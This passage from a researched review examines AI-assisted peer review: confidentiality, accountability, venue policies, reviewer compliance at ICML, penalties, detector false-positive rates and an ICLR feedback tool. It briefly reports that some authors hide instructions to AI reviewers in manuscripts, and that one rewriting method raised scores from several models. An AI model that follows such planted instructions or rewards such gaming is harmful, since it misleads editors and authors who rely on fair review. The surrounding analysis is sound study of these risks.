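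*AI-assisted peer review*, a literature review, describes a possible feedback loop in which papers and reports may come to resemble each other and miss the same anomalies if authors and reviewers both use models with similar tendencies. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which most conferences forbid.

### Who answers for a report?

A reviewer who submits a report vouches for its contents. If a model supplied those contents, the reviewer may be unable to defend them, and the company behind the model has no duty to the author. In Nesseler's case, the chief editor answered that a report counts as genuine unless the reviewer has ticked the box declaring AI use. The reviewers remained formally responsible, but nobody asked them to explain anything, and the author kept waiting.

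Even before LLMs, authors could seldom hold reviewers to account. Most reviewers are anonymous, and at one ecology journal that let them sign their reviews, only 5.6% did, according to Porsdam Mann and colleagues. With LLMs, however, an editor can no longer assume that a person holds the view in the report.

Uploading a manuscript to an AI tool also raises a confidentiality problem, because it gives a company someone else's unpublished work. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* bans reviewers from using AI tools mainly for this reason, according to *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*. The policy points to two recent disputes. A computational biologist who had long used Claude for work on a group of enzymes questioned the basis of a discovery about them by Anthropic, and a mathematician alleged that OpenAI may have exploited his group's input when it announced a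 solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. Both companies deny it. Neither dispute concerned a manuscript under review, so they are evidence of unease among researchers but not of leaks through peer review.

Contracts can reduce this risk. When the *Organization Science* editors sent thousands of abstracts and reviews to Pangram for their study, the company agreed to delete the texts and not train its general model on them. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a personal chatbot account usually hasn't negotiated any such terms.

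The effect on authors' trust is hard to predict. Nesseler objects that authors may wait half a year for comments that their own AI could have produced in under a minute. In a survey cited by Baumann and colleagues, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. But when AAAI added a labelled AI review to its human ones for 2026, the authors, reviewers and organisers who answered its survey preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, though they found them more likely to dwell on minor issues. The two surveys asked different people different questions. Both results are compatible with researchers minding undisclosed AI reviews, or AI reviews that replace people, more than labelled additions, but neither survey tested this.

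### Practice in judging

Early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, according to Verma, and reviewing is one way they learn to tell a good paper from a bad one. Gartenberg and colleagues describe research as a craft people learn by struggling with it, and warn that delegating the struggle could erode the ability to recognise a meaningful question. If so, the harm to journals would appear years later, when today's junior reviewers become editors.

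A related danger, that people defer to wrong recommendations, is better documented. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, cite experiments in which people often adopted an algorithm's wrong recommendations, even on tasks they could do perfectly alone, partly because they were uncomfortable contradicting a system that an institution had endorsed. They did this less when they thought their decision had serious consequences. These are immediate effects, and Bhargava and colleagues say it is an open question whether reviewers learn to be lazy in the long term.

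The hope is that reviewers will spend the time they save on harder questions. In *Attitudes and perceptions toward the use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, a survey of researchers about peer review in medical journals, 39% of 1,014 respondents agreed that chatbots could let reviewers provide deeper or more critical evaluations, 26% disagreed and 34% were unsure. More (62.5%) expected a lighter workload. A junior reviewer could learn from a model by writing an independent report first and then checking what the model found that they had missed, but reviewers in a hurry have little reason to work in that order.

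### Models as judges of science

Some critics object to giving models authority over science, however good their reviews are. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI, including the Arbiter, which would help handle the large volume of papers and remove human bias from decisions about them. Messeri and Crockett argue that the promise of removing bias rests on an "illusion of objectivity", because a model embeds the standpoints of its developers and training data while appearing to have none.

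They argue that this makes it hard to notice a "scientific monoculture", in which one set of methods, questions and viewpoints crowds out the rest. Scientists could then produce more papers but understand less. They expect the danger to grow as models improve, since people will trust better models more. They cite experiments showing that people trust AI more for tasks that seem objective and when their workload is high, as a reviewer's is in the week of a deadline.

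Messeri and Crockett don't oppose all use of AI in research, and their account of how it could go wrong is a theory, not a measurement. Differences between model versions support part of that theory, because if two versions of Claude give most papers different verdicts, neither can be neutral. But these differences are also evidence against a lasting monoculture, since the preferences built into a model may change before a field has time to conform to them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *May the AI Be with Science* (2025) warns that because a handful of models dominate, they could influence which directions science takes if their decisions are subjective.

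Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* that if science is a vocation grounded in argument, curiosity and care, researchers can't hand judgement over to machines. This objection would hold even if models judged papers better than people do. It applies much less to using a model to check a proof or a reference list, because the reviewer still has to judge the paper. Anyone who accepts the objection should object equally to a human reviewer who skims the paper and writes four lines.

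### Too many papers for too few reviewers

The case for using models begins with rising submissions. At *Organization Science*, they have risen by 42%, and AI-assisted writing accounts for nearly all of the increase. The true rise may be larger, because the period Gartenberg and colleagues label "before ChatGPT" runs until November 2023, a year after its release. The journal has gone from six to eleven deputy editors and from about 30 to 60 senior editors, and some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. *Management Science* received 4,710 submissions in 2024 and 5,735 in 2025, a rise of 22%. AAAI received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Jessica Hullman, in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, reports that TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many in 19.

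Reviewers were becoming harder to find even before ChatGPT. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study of five Elsevier journals where reviewers accepted 43.6% of invitations in 2010 and 30.9% in 2017. At those rates, the number of invitations an editor needed to get one reviewer rose from about 2.3 to 3.2.

Bhargava and colleagues use a standard result from queueing theory to show why a moderate increase in submissions can cause long delays. If a journal can process μ manuscripts a month and λ arrive, the expected time to a decision is

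*T* = 1/(μ − λ)

If a journal can handle 100 submissions a month, an increase from 80 to 90 doubles the expected time to a decision, and an increase from 90 to 95 doubles it again. The editors must then accept the delay, find more reviewers, or let reviewers spend less time on each paper, which makes decisions less accurate. Hullman describes how noisier decisions can add to the load by giving authors more reason to submit sloppy papers in the hope of getting lucky.

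Defenders of AI review also point out that human reviewers are flawed. Besides missing most planted errors and disagreeing about verdicts, human reviewers favour famous authors. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a computer science conference where reviewers who could see the authors' names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper if an author was famous, and 2.10 times if an author worked at a prestigious company.

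Scientists who checked criticisms in the *Nature*-family study confirmed that models do find things people miss. Verma reports that about half of the reviewers and chairs who answered the survey at AAAI agreed that the AI reviews had found issues human reviewers would have missed. About one in seven said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and more than half said it had not. In *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, Kohane expects AI reviewing to spread rapidly and raise the quality of reviews.

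*The Sound We Haven't Heard Before* (2026), a commentary on Bhargava and colleagues' proposal, disputes that volume is the main threat. It argues that tired editors are good at recognising derivative work, and that a model trained on what journals have already rewarded can't produce the novelty they value. *Organization Science* desk-rejected 70% of heavily AI-written papers, against 44% of those with little or no AI writing, which is consistent with the first claim. The second claim is an assertion. Editors who recognise a derivative paper also still have to spend time on it.

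### How much weight can reviewers give a model?

Bhargava and colleagues propose that each journal run its own AI review as soon as a paper arrives. The paper's authors would write a short response, and the human reviewers would then receive the paper, the AI review and the response. The AI review would not include a recommendation on acceptance, and people would remain responsible for judging novelty, contribution and impact.

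Their mathematical model shows when this would make decisions more accurate. Each reviewer's final estimate of a paper's quality gives weight ω to the AI review and 1 − ω to the reviewer's own view. If the AI's error has variance *a*, each person's own error has variance *h*, and there are *m* reviewers, the error variance of the panel's average is

ω²*a* + (1 − ω)²*h*/*m*

The first term doesn't contain *m*, so adding reviewers can't reduce it. In their main example, three unaided reviewers have *h* = 1.43, which gives a variance of 1.43/3 = 0.476. The journal then drops one reviewer and gives the other two half as much time again, which lowers *h* to 1.20. The AI is less accurate than any of the people, with *a* = 2. At a weight of 20% the variance is 0.463, slightly better than before. Bhargava and colleagues give the result only for that weight, but the formula supplies the others:

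| Weight on the AI review | Error variance, two reviewers with AI | Compared with three unaided reviewers (0.476) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.598 | Worse |
| 10% | 0.505 | Worse |
| 20% | 0.463 | Better |
| 30% | 0.473 | Slightly better |
| 40% | 0.535 | Worse |
| 50% | 0.650 | Much worse |

The new arrangement reduces the variance only if reviewers give the AI a weight between about 15% and 31%, and then by 3% at best. An inaccurate model can therefore help, but only if reviewers neither ignore it nor rely on it heavily. In the most favourable example, where the AI is more accurate and also makes reviewers more productive, the upper limit rises to about 45%. The calculation assumes that the AI's errors have no consistent direction, so it leaves out general leniency, bias towards confident prose and bias against unusual work, the faults that most worry critics.

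Baumann and colleagues argue that such faults should rule out AI-generated reviews for now. They say that before any system produces reviews, it must preserve the variety of views among reviewers and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science. Current models failed both requirements in their tests. They answer the objection that people are biased too by arguing that human biases partly cancel out, whereas models share the same ones. An author who learns to please one human reviewer gains nothing with the others, but a single rewriting method raised scores from all three models they tested.

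They also found that human scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions better than scores from reviews that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average human score reached 0.82 and the average AI score reached 0.71. Part of that gap probably exists because most papers with both kinds of review had more human ones, and an average of several scores is more reliable than a single score.

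Besides the two conditions, Baumann and colleagues want three things before a venue uses a system at scale: deliberate attacks on it to find weaknesses, proof that it rarely reports false errors (existing error-detection tools have had false positive rates as high as 35%), and publication of its prompts and model versions. Hullman agrees that review tools need more rigour but thinks resistance to gaming is the wrong test, because authors can game any automated check that directs reviewers' attention. Hullman wants developers to state the assumptions about good science behind each check and the side effects they are willing to accept.

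Bhargava and colleagues also want experiments, and propose withholding the AI review from a random group of reviewers to measure its influence. They disagree with Baumann and colleagues mainly about what happens while journals wait for the results. Reviewers already use models privately, so a journal that waits for proof will still receive AI-assisted reviews, but it can't see the prompts or errors behind them. An official tool would at least let the journal measure the shared error, and might give reviewers less reason to use their own models.

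No one has tested whether it would do so, and Bhargava and colleagues concede that private use would not disappear. A reviewer who reads the official AI review and then asks a chatbot for more weaknesses gives models more weight than the journal planned. In their main example, if the models' total weight exceeded 31%, the paper would be judged less well than by three people working alone.

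## What do venues allow, what must reviewers disclose, and do they comply?

Some venues forbid reviewers from asking a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses, others require them to disclose it, and many have no rule on this. The rules also change from year to year. ICML banned all its reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, then allowed some of them to in 2026. NeurIPS told reviewers in 2025 not to share submissions with "anyone or any LLMs", and a year later it planned to provide them with an LLM.

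### Conferences and medical journals

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* covers the reviewer rules of 111 leading venues, which Fichtl and colleagues read between 1 and 27 May 2026. Of these, 63 are conferences in AI, language processing and related fields that hold one of the top two grades in CORE, a ranking of computing conferences. The other 48 are medical journals, the eight with the highest impact factors in each of six specialties.

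| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| The venue runs its own AI reviews | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

According to Fichtl and colleagues, the difference fits medicine's more developed system of publication ethics, particularly the recommendations that most medical journals subscribe to from an international committee of medical editors. Many journals also take their policy from their publisher, so the 28 bans probably came from far fewer than 28 separate decisions.

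"Partly allowed" also means different things in the two fields. The conferences mostly list permitted uses, usually improving the language of a report, while the journals mostly list prohibited ones. Of the 18 journals, 15 forbid uploading the manuscript.

### Six rules side by side

The table below compares six rules in more detail. ICML ran two policies side by side in 2026. The NeurIPS rule comes from its 2026 handbook. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* covers the 2027 conference, whose reviews were written in autumn 2026. The publisher Elsevier updated its rules in 2026, and *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explained them on 19 August. PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of preprints, announced its new rule on 29 October in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026).

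| Rule | What reviewers may use AI for | What they must keep out of the tool | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, conservative | Nothing, apart from AI built into ordinary search engines and spelling or grammar checkers | Everything | Nothing, since use is banned |
| ICML 2026, permissive | Understanding the paper and related work; polishing the review | Nothing, if the tool doesn't train on the data and limits how long it keeps them | Nothing |
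| NeurIPS 2026 | Whatever the conference's own LLM offers, on specified papers only | Submissions, in the case of any other LLM | Nothing separate, since the conference planned to log the exchanges |
| ICLR 2027 | "Limited and responsible" help with writing | Papers and reviews, if the tool might not keep them confidential (2026 rule) | Any use; for generated or edited text, also the reviewer's original assessment and the exchanges with the LLM |
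| Elsevier, August 2026 | Improving the language and structure of their own report; general literature searches | Any part of the manuscript, even with a private tool | The tool and the purpose, except for basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks |
| PREreview, October 2026 | Polishing a few sentences; more than that if declared | Whole preprints and datasets | Help with ideas, structure or the language of a whole review |

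The ACL, the association behind the main language-processing conferences, last revised its rules on 26 September 2025 (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024, *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*). Saha and colleagues quote the version that the EMNLP conference applied in 2025, which allowed reviewers to use LLMs for paraphrasing, grammar checks and proofreading, "but not for the content" of reviews. ACL Rolling Review also tells reviewers not to give confidential material to outside services that may keep it.

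*Science* forbade reviewers to use generative AI at all as of 18 September 2025, while PLOS and Wiley let them use it to translate or edit their own comments. Hoch (2025), PLOS's head of publication ethics, describes these policies in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*. According to Kim and colleagues, *Nature*, which belongs to Springer Nature, let reviewers use AI only for help with language as of August 2026. It lets them share a paper's content with AI tools, but not with "unsecured or public AI tools". The US National Institutes of Health, which funds research, had already barred grant reviewers in June 2023 from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly to protect confidentiality.

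Specialists interpret some of these rules differently, even in two papers that share an author. Saha and colleagues describe ICLR 2026 and ACL Rolling Review as venues that allow only polishing. Kim and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the few venues that rule out no particular kind of help, and ACL Rolling Review among those that allow help with background, such as checking proofs, as well as polishing. Reviewers with four papers to read and a deadline are unlikely to interpret the rules more consistently.

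### Polishing a confidential report

Confidentiality is the most common reason for a strict rule, and it applies to the report as well as the paper, because a useful report contains many unpublished details. Suppose a reviewer of the imaginary flood-forecasting paper writes that "the 94% accuracy is inflated, because the test images come from the same floods as the training images". If the reviewer pastes that sentence into a chatbot to improve the English, they reveal the paper's result and method.

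Panda tells Elsevier's reviewers to share no text, data, figures or findings from the manuscript, but also encourages them to use AI to make their comments clearer. Taken literally, the two instructions leave little to polish except comments too vague to reveal anything, which are the least useful in a report. ACM, the main professional society for computing, lets reviewers use an LLM to improve a review's readability, but they may not give a non-confidential tool any confidential text from the draft. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, written for a computer-architecture conference, forbid reviewers to use LLMs "in any way whatsoever", because even a draft review indirectly discloses the paper.

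ICML's permissive policy, by contrast, let reviewers upload the whole paper to a tool with suitable privacy terms. It is hard to know how many reviewers checked those terms. In Kim and colleagues' survey, reviewers specified the type of account for 333 of the tools they named. They used only 16.2% of these tools through company or university accounts, which are the most likely to offer such terms by default, and 59.2% through standard accounts. A standard account can comply if its owner has opted out of training, but Kim and colleagues did not ask about that.

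Besides confidentiality, Hoch gives three reasons for restricting reviewers' use of AI: it can make assessment less rigorous and specific, let reviewers pass off a model's output as their own, and make manipulation by paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) easier. A private tool solves only the confidentiality problem. As more universities provide such tools, venues that have relied on confidentiality will have to decide whether they have other objections to a reviewer reading an LLM's account of a paper.

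### Where support ends and judgement begins

Most venues that allow some LLM use let it support the reviewer but not judge the paper. Many researchers seem to want this distinction. For *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 area and program chairs from conferences on AI and human-computer interaction and analysed 448 social media posts about AI in peer review. In both, they found broad support for AI help with clarity and structure, and broad agreement that people should judge novelty, contribution and whether to accept a paper. About a fifth of the posts made this distinction explicitly. The posts came from keyword searches in English, so that share describes only the sample, not researchers in general.

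When these posts listed acceptable uses, they often included summarising the paper. That is the weak point of the distinction, because a summary has to leave things out. Without making a judgement, an LLM could accurately describe the flood paper as "a neural network that predicts floods from satellite images, tested on one river" or as "an extension of earlier radar-based flood models to optical images". The first summary would lead the reviewer to start reading with the number of rivers in mind, and the second would lead them to start by wondering whether the extension is new.

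Under ICML's permissive policy, the wording of a prompt could determine whether it was allowed. Reviewers could ask an LLM to help them understand the paper and related work, but not to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses or judge its quality or significance. The questions below are invented.

| Probably allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| "Which earlier flood models does this paper build on, and what does it add to them?" | "Is the idea new?" |
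| "Which floods do the training and test images come from?" | "Is the evaluation sound?" |
| "How did the authors tune the methods they compare theirs with?" | "Are the comparisons fair?" |

A good answer to any question on the left mostly answers the one beside it. The first pair matters most for originality, because reviewers judge whether an idea is new largely by comparing it with earlier work, and ICML allowed LLMs to help with earlier work.

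The distinction still helps keep reviewers responsible for their conclusions. The questions on the left produce facts that a reviewer can check against the paper, and the reviewer still has to draw the conclusion, while someone who asks for a verdict can simply accept it. The distinction does much less to protect the reviewer's choice of what to examine.

*Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, one reviewer's account of working under the permissive policy, reports that the LLM helped most in checking whether the authors had tuned the competing methods properly. This meant following details through the paper, the cited work and the appendix. The reviewer used to skim these details when tired, and suspects that most reviewers do. Such checks improve a review and fall within the rules, but they also draw attention to the appendix. Some of the rise in appendix criticism that Ghosh and colleagues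 found in ICLR reviews could therefore have come from permitted LLM use.

When reviewers use an LLM may matter more than what they use it for. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to look for related work only after drafting their review, so that they don't discover the authors' identities before forming an opinion. Using an LLM only after drafting would likewise stop its summary from shaping a reviewer's first reading. One respondent to Kim and colleagues' survey recommended that reviewers "form all evaluations independently first" and use the LLM only for wording. Reviewers are most tempted to get help understanding a paper before they have read it, but ICML's permissive policy doesn't require them to form their own evaluation first.

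Stricter venues avoid the problem, mostly as a by-product of confidentiality rules that stop reviewers from uploading a paper to get a summary. For example, the *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* of RESPECT, a computing-education conference, prohibit reviewers from submitting papers to tools that include "summarizers".

### What ICML's reviewers did

ICML based its two-policy system on the preferences of authors and reviewers. Authors required the LLM ban for 29.4% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy, and the rest would accept either. Except for 486 reviewers whom area chairs recruited late, every reviewer under the ban had asked for it or agreed to it.

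Many reviewers reported breaking the LLM policy they worked under. Kim and colleagues received 1,486 responses to their anonymous survey of reviewers and chairs in July 2026. Of the 732 reviewers who recalled working under the ban, 165 (22.5%) reported using an LLM. Of the 425 who recalled the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use. After correcting for the overrepresentation of top-rated reviewers among the respondents, the figures are 23.3% and 35.9%.

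| Use reported under the permissive policy | Status | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | Forbidden | 24.2% |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |
| Checking technical correctness | Not mentioned | 40.7% |
| Expanding notes into full text | Not mentioned | 22.8% |
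| Understanding, evaluating or answering the authors' replies | Not mentioned | 15.3% |
| Combining views from several reviews | Not mentioned | 4.5% |

The policy didn't mention checking proofs, the most common use in this table. Checking a proof could count as understanding the paper or as judging it, and two in five reviewers apparently treated it as understanding, which was allowed. If ICML had classed it as judgement, the rate of forbidden use would have been at least 40.7%.

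The two headline rates don't show which policy reviewers obeyed more, because the ban prohibited even correcting grammar with ChatGPT. A more useful comparison is the share of reviewers who reported letting an LLM do some of the judging. That was 36.5% under the permissive policy and at most 22.5% under the ban, since only 22.5% there reported using an LLM for anything. Part of this difference must come from self-selection, because reviewers who wanted to use LLMs had chosen the permissive policy. Reviewers under the ban probably also under-reported their use, since Pangram found much more of it than they disclosed.

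Even among reviewers who had asked for the ban and were assigned to it, Pangram classed only 59% of reviews as human-written. Pangram flagged none of the old human reviews that Saha and colleagues tested, so error is unlikely to explain the remaining 41%. Some of these reviewers may have thought the ban didn't cover polishing, although the policy exempted only tools "not traditionally LLM-based", such as spelling checkers.

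Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful LLM use mostly blamed the number of papers they had to review, lack of time, and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. One said they relied on the LLM more than intended because of "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load". Others felt the review was no longer entirely their own. Even so, 82.6% of reviewers who used an LLM said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews.

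ICML's ban did restrain many reviewers. Of the 609 who explained why they had not used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. Fewer mentioned protecting their independent judgement (22.2%) or distrusting the models (21.5%), and 11.8% objected on principle to machines reviewing papers. Many of those who cited the policy might have started using an LLM if ICML had dropped the ban.

Respondents were more willing to let LLMs support reviewers than judge papers. When asked to assume that everyone would comply, reviewers and area chairs were most willing to allow polishing, help with understanding and help with related work. They were far less willing to let LLMs assess originality or significance, although at least 72% of each group would let an LLM help assess some aspect of a paper. There is some tension between trusting LLMs with related work and not trusting them with originality,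 for the reason given above. Respondents may have expected the LLM only to find papers and the reviewer to compare them.

ICML is one conference in a field whose members know these tools well, so its rates may not apply to a medical journal. But people break rules on AI use in many kinds of work. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy.

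### Penalties at ICML

ICML enforced the ban with its own check for reviewers who had given the paper to an LLM. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 18 March, while reviewing was still under way. The organisers had found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers that broke the ban, and a person had confirmed every case.

ICML deleted all 795 reviews that broke the ban and removed the 51 reviewers who had broken it in more than half of their reports. The heaviest penalty was for the 398 offenders who were reviewing in return for having submitted a paper. ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they were the designated reviewers, about 2% of all submissions, regardless of quality. It had warned reviewers of the rule, and they had agreed to it.

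Two features of this penalty are hard to defend as fair: innocent co-authors lost their papers, and the other 108 offenders, who had no submission at stake, lost only their reviews. Area chairs also had to find new reviewers for papers that had lost theirs. But a conference has few other ways to punish a volunteer, and deleting reviews alone would hardly deter someone who didn't want to write them.

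ICML caught only a small share of offenders. Roughly 11,300 reviewers worked under the ban. If those it did not catch used LLMs at the survey's rate of 22.5%, there were about 2,900 offenders, and ICML caught one in six. The true share caught is probably lower, because some survey respondents will not have admitted their use. Agarwal and colleagues warned that the check might catch only the most "egregious and careless" uses, and some survey respondents called it "already obsolete".

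The same check also flagged reviews under the permissive policy, but ICML took no action on them. Those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to an LLM and have it polish their text, so a flag could not show that they had broken the policy.

ICLR has focused on what reviews contain. On 19 November 2025, after complaints about reviews for its 2026 edition, ICLR (2025) announced that reviewers who posted false claims, misrepresentations or invented references would face penalties, up to the rejection of their own papers. It used detectors only to decide which reviews to look at first, and relied on area chairs to judge them. The same rules apply whether a careless reviewer used ChatGPT or not, so nobody has to prove who wrote what. But the rules don't penalize an accurate review that addresses the wrong things, such as one that makes ten correct remarks about the flood paper's appendix and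 never considers its idea.

Several of Kim and colleagues' respondents wanted to move further in that direction and hold reviewers accountable for whatever they sign. Few said that poor compliance would change which policy they preferred. Of those, some wanted a total ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand, while others wanted to allow broad use because they thought unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

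### How many honest reviewers would a detector accuse?

A venue that allows polishing and forbids everything else needs to tell the two apart. Saha and colleagues used 50,156 reviews to test whether detectors can do this. They began with 3,499 human reviews from 2013 to 2017 and had LLMs polish them, expand their main points, or write new reviews of the same papers. They also ran 2,000 of the results through a tool that disguises LLM text. The table shows how often five detectors flagged reviews in the harder part of this collection, which used five LLMs and varied prompts. For Pangram and GPTZero, it counts only reviews labeled "AI", not those labeled "mixed".

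| Detector | LLM wrote the review from the paper and guidelines | LLM expanded a reviewer's points | LLM polished a human review | Human review | Wrongly flagged per 10,000 polished reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 310 |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 340 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 460 |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
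| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 10 |

The two detectors that almost never flag an honest reviewer's work also miss most LLM-written reviews. Giving a detector part of the paper as well as the review didn't solve this. LogLikelihood then caught 59.8% of the reviews in the first column, up from 46.0%, but it also began to flag polished reviews, at a rate of 4.2%.

Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate would lead to 2,250 wrongful accusations at a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025, which had over 75,000 reviews. That is the worst case, which assumes every review is honest and polished with an LLM. In the ICML survey, about 37% of reviewers reported polishing with an LLM. If that share of the 75,000 reviews were honest and polished, there would be a little over 800 wrongful accusations, which is still far too many.

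ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. If a reviewer writes four reviews and uses an LLM only to polish them, the chance that Pangram labels at least one "AI" is 1 − 0.969⁴ = 12%, assuming that the errors are independent. If Pangram mislabels some people's writing more often than others', fewer reviewers would be affected, but their reviews would be mislabeled repeatedly.

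The risk also depends on which LLM polished the review. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B, a smaller model that anyone can download. Over four reviews, the chance of at least one wrong flag is about 2% with GPT-5 and 20% with Qwen. A reviewer who runs an open model on their own computer to keep the paper confidential might therefore be more likely to be accused than one who uses ChatGPT.

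Trying to avoid suspicion can make a review more likely to be flagged. When Saha and colleagues ran polished human reviews through the disguising tool, the share that GPTZero flagged rose from 3.0% to 65.6%.

Saha and colleagues conclude that venues can't currently enforce a rule that permits only polishing. That is right if venues penalize reviewers on a detector's verdict alone. It is less clear if the detector only prompts a closer look and reviewers can prove their innocence, for example with an earlier draft. A total ban is easier to enforce with Pangram, which flagged no human reviews, although it would miss most polishing. GPTZero is unsuitable even for enforcing a total ban. If every reviewer complied with a ban covering 53,000 reviews, as at ICML, its 1% error rate would still produce about 530 false accusations.

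### Declaring the use of AI

For its 2026 edition, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM. Under the current rule, reviewers who generate or edit text with an LLM must also submit the assessment they originally wrote themselves and everything they typed into the LLM. Authors don't see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may. ICLR treats a large mismatch between the original and final reviews as misrepresentation, and forbids using AI to write the original.

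If a detector wrongly flags a review, the reviewer can then point to the original. The rule also makes polishing with an LLM more work, apparently on purpose, since ICLR suggests that reviewers submit their own unedited text instead. A dishonest reviewer can evade the rule by having an LLM write both versions or by not declaring LLM use.

Few published figures show how often journal reviewers declare AI use, so it is hard to say whether disclosure rules work. Detector rates don't show whether reviewers complied. Gusev's detector MELD flagged 31.4% of recent reviews at PLOS, but PLOS lets reviewers edit their comments with AI, and a flagged reviewer may well have told the editor. ICLR could help by publishing how many of its 76,139 reviews for 2026 came with a declaration, for comparison with the number that detectors flagged.

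There are reasons to expect low disclosure rates. In the workplace survey that Kim and colleagues cite, more than half of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. Many reviewers also have something to lose by disclosing AI use. PREreview marks declared reviews as "AI-supported" at the top of the page and doesn't add them to the reviewer's ORCID record, which many researchers use to document their work. Sansing explains that AI-generated text can't properly be credited to the reviewer and says the policy isn't meant to be punitive. But a reviewer who came up with every idea in a report and had an AI translate all of it loses the credit by disclosing this. PREreview tries to limit this harm by exempting light polishing and inviting people to write in their own language.

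Kim and colleagues suggest that conferences make disclosure routine, with a form on which a reviewer might write that an LLM helped check whether a theorem was correct. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* for QIP 2027, a quantum-information conference, comes close to this. It allows AI as an assistant and gives reviewers a field in the review form where they can describe how and how much they used it.

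Most disclosure rules record help with writing better than help with reading. Panda's model statement for Elsevier includes the tool, its purpose and confirmation that the reviewer checked the result. ICLR asks for an original assessment only from reviewers who used an LLM to generate or edit text. A reviewer who read an LLM's summary of the flood paper first and then wrote the whole report alone would have to disclose this to ICLR, but apparently would not have to submit an original assessment, even though the summary may have determined what the report is about. An editor who wants to know whether the reviewer considered the paper's idea independently would be helped more by knowing whether the reviewer read the paper before asking an LLM about it.

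## Can review forms and official tools keep attention on a paper's contribution?

A reviewer can follow every rule on LLM use without considering whether a paper's idea is new. Conferences can also influence what reviewers evaluate by commenting on draft reviews, adding an AI review, giving routine checks to software, or changing the questions on the review form. ICLR has tried commenting on drafts and AAAI has tried adding AI reviews, both on thousands of papers. ICLR got more specific reviews and AAAI got more technical criticism, but neither tool did much to improve the evaluation of originality.

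### Comments on a draft review

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built for ICLR 2025 that compared each new review with the paper and looked for three faults: comments too vague to act on, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 each drafted suggestions for the reviewer. A third merged the two lists, a fourth removed errors and nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the result. The feedback then had to pass automatic checks, including one that it did more than restate the review. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review.

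Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore it. Authors and area chairs never saw it. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The tool pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for feedback. Of the 44,831 reviews, 22,467 were selected and 18,946 received feedback. The tool found nothing to improve in most of the other selected reviews.

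| Outcome | Selected for feedback | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that the reviewer revised | 26.6% (of those that got feedback) | 9.4% |
| Average words added | 21 | 7 |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Average length of the authors' reply, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% (at least one review selected) | 30.8% |

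The first row slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out selected reviews that were already good. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of all selected reviews, so the effect is still at least 13 percentage points.

Reviewers who revised after getting feedback added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 of these revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues took these reviews only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, so the 89% doesn't cover most of the reviewers who received feedback.

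The feedback had no significant effect on average scores or acceptance. The difference in acceptance has a margin of error of nearly two points, so a small increase remains possible. The tool changed the text of many reviews but very few scores, which is expected because it gives advice on wording after the reviewer has judged the paper.

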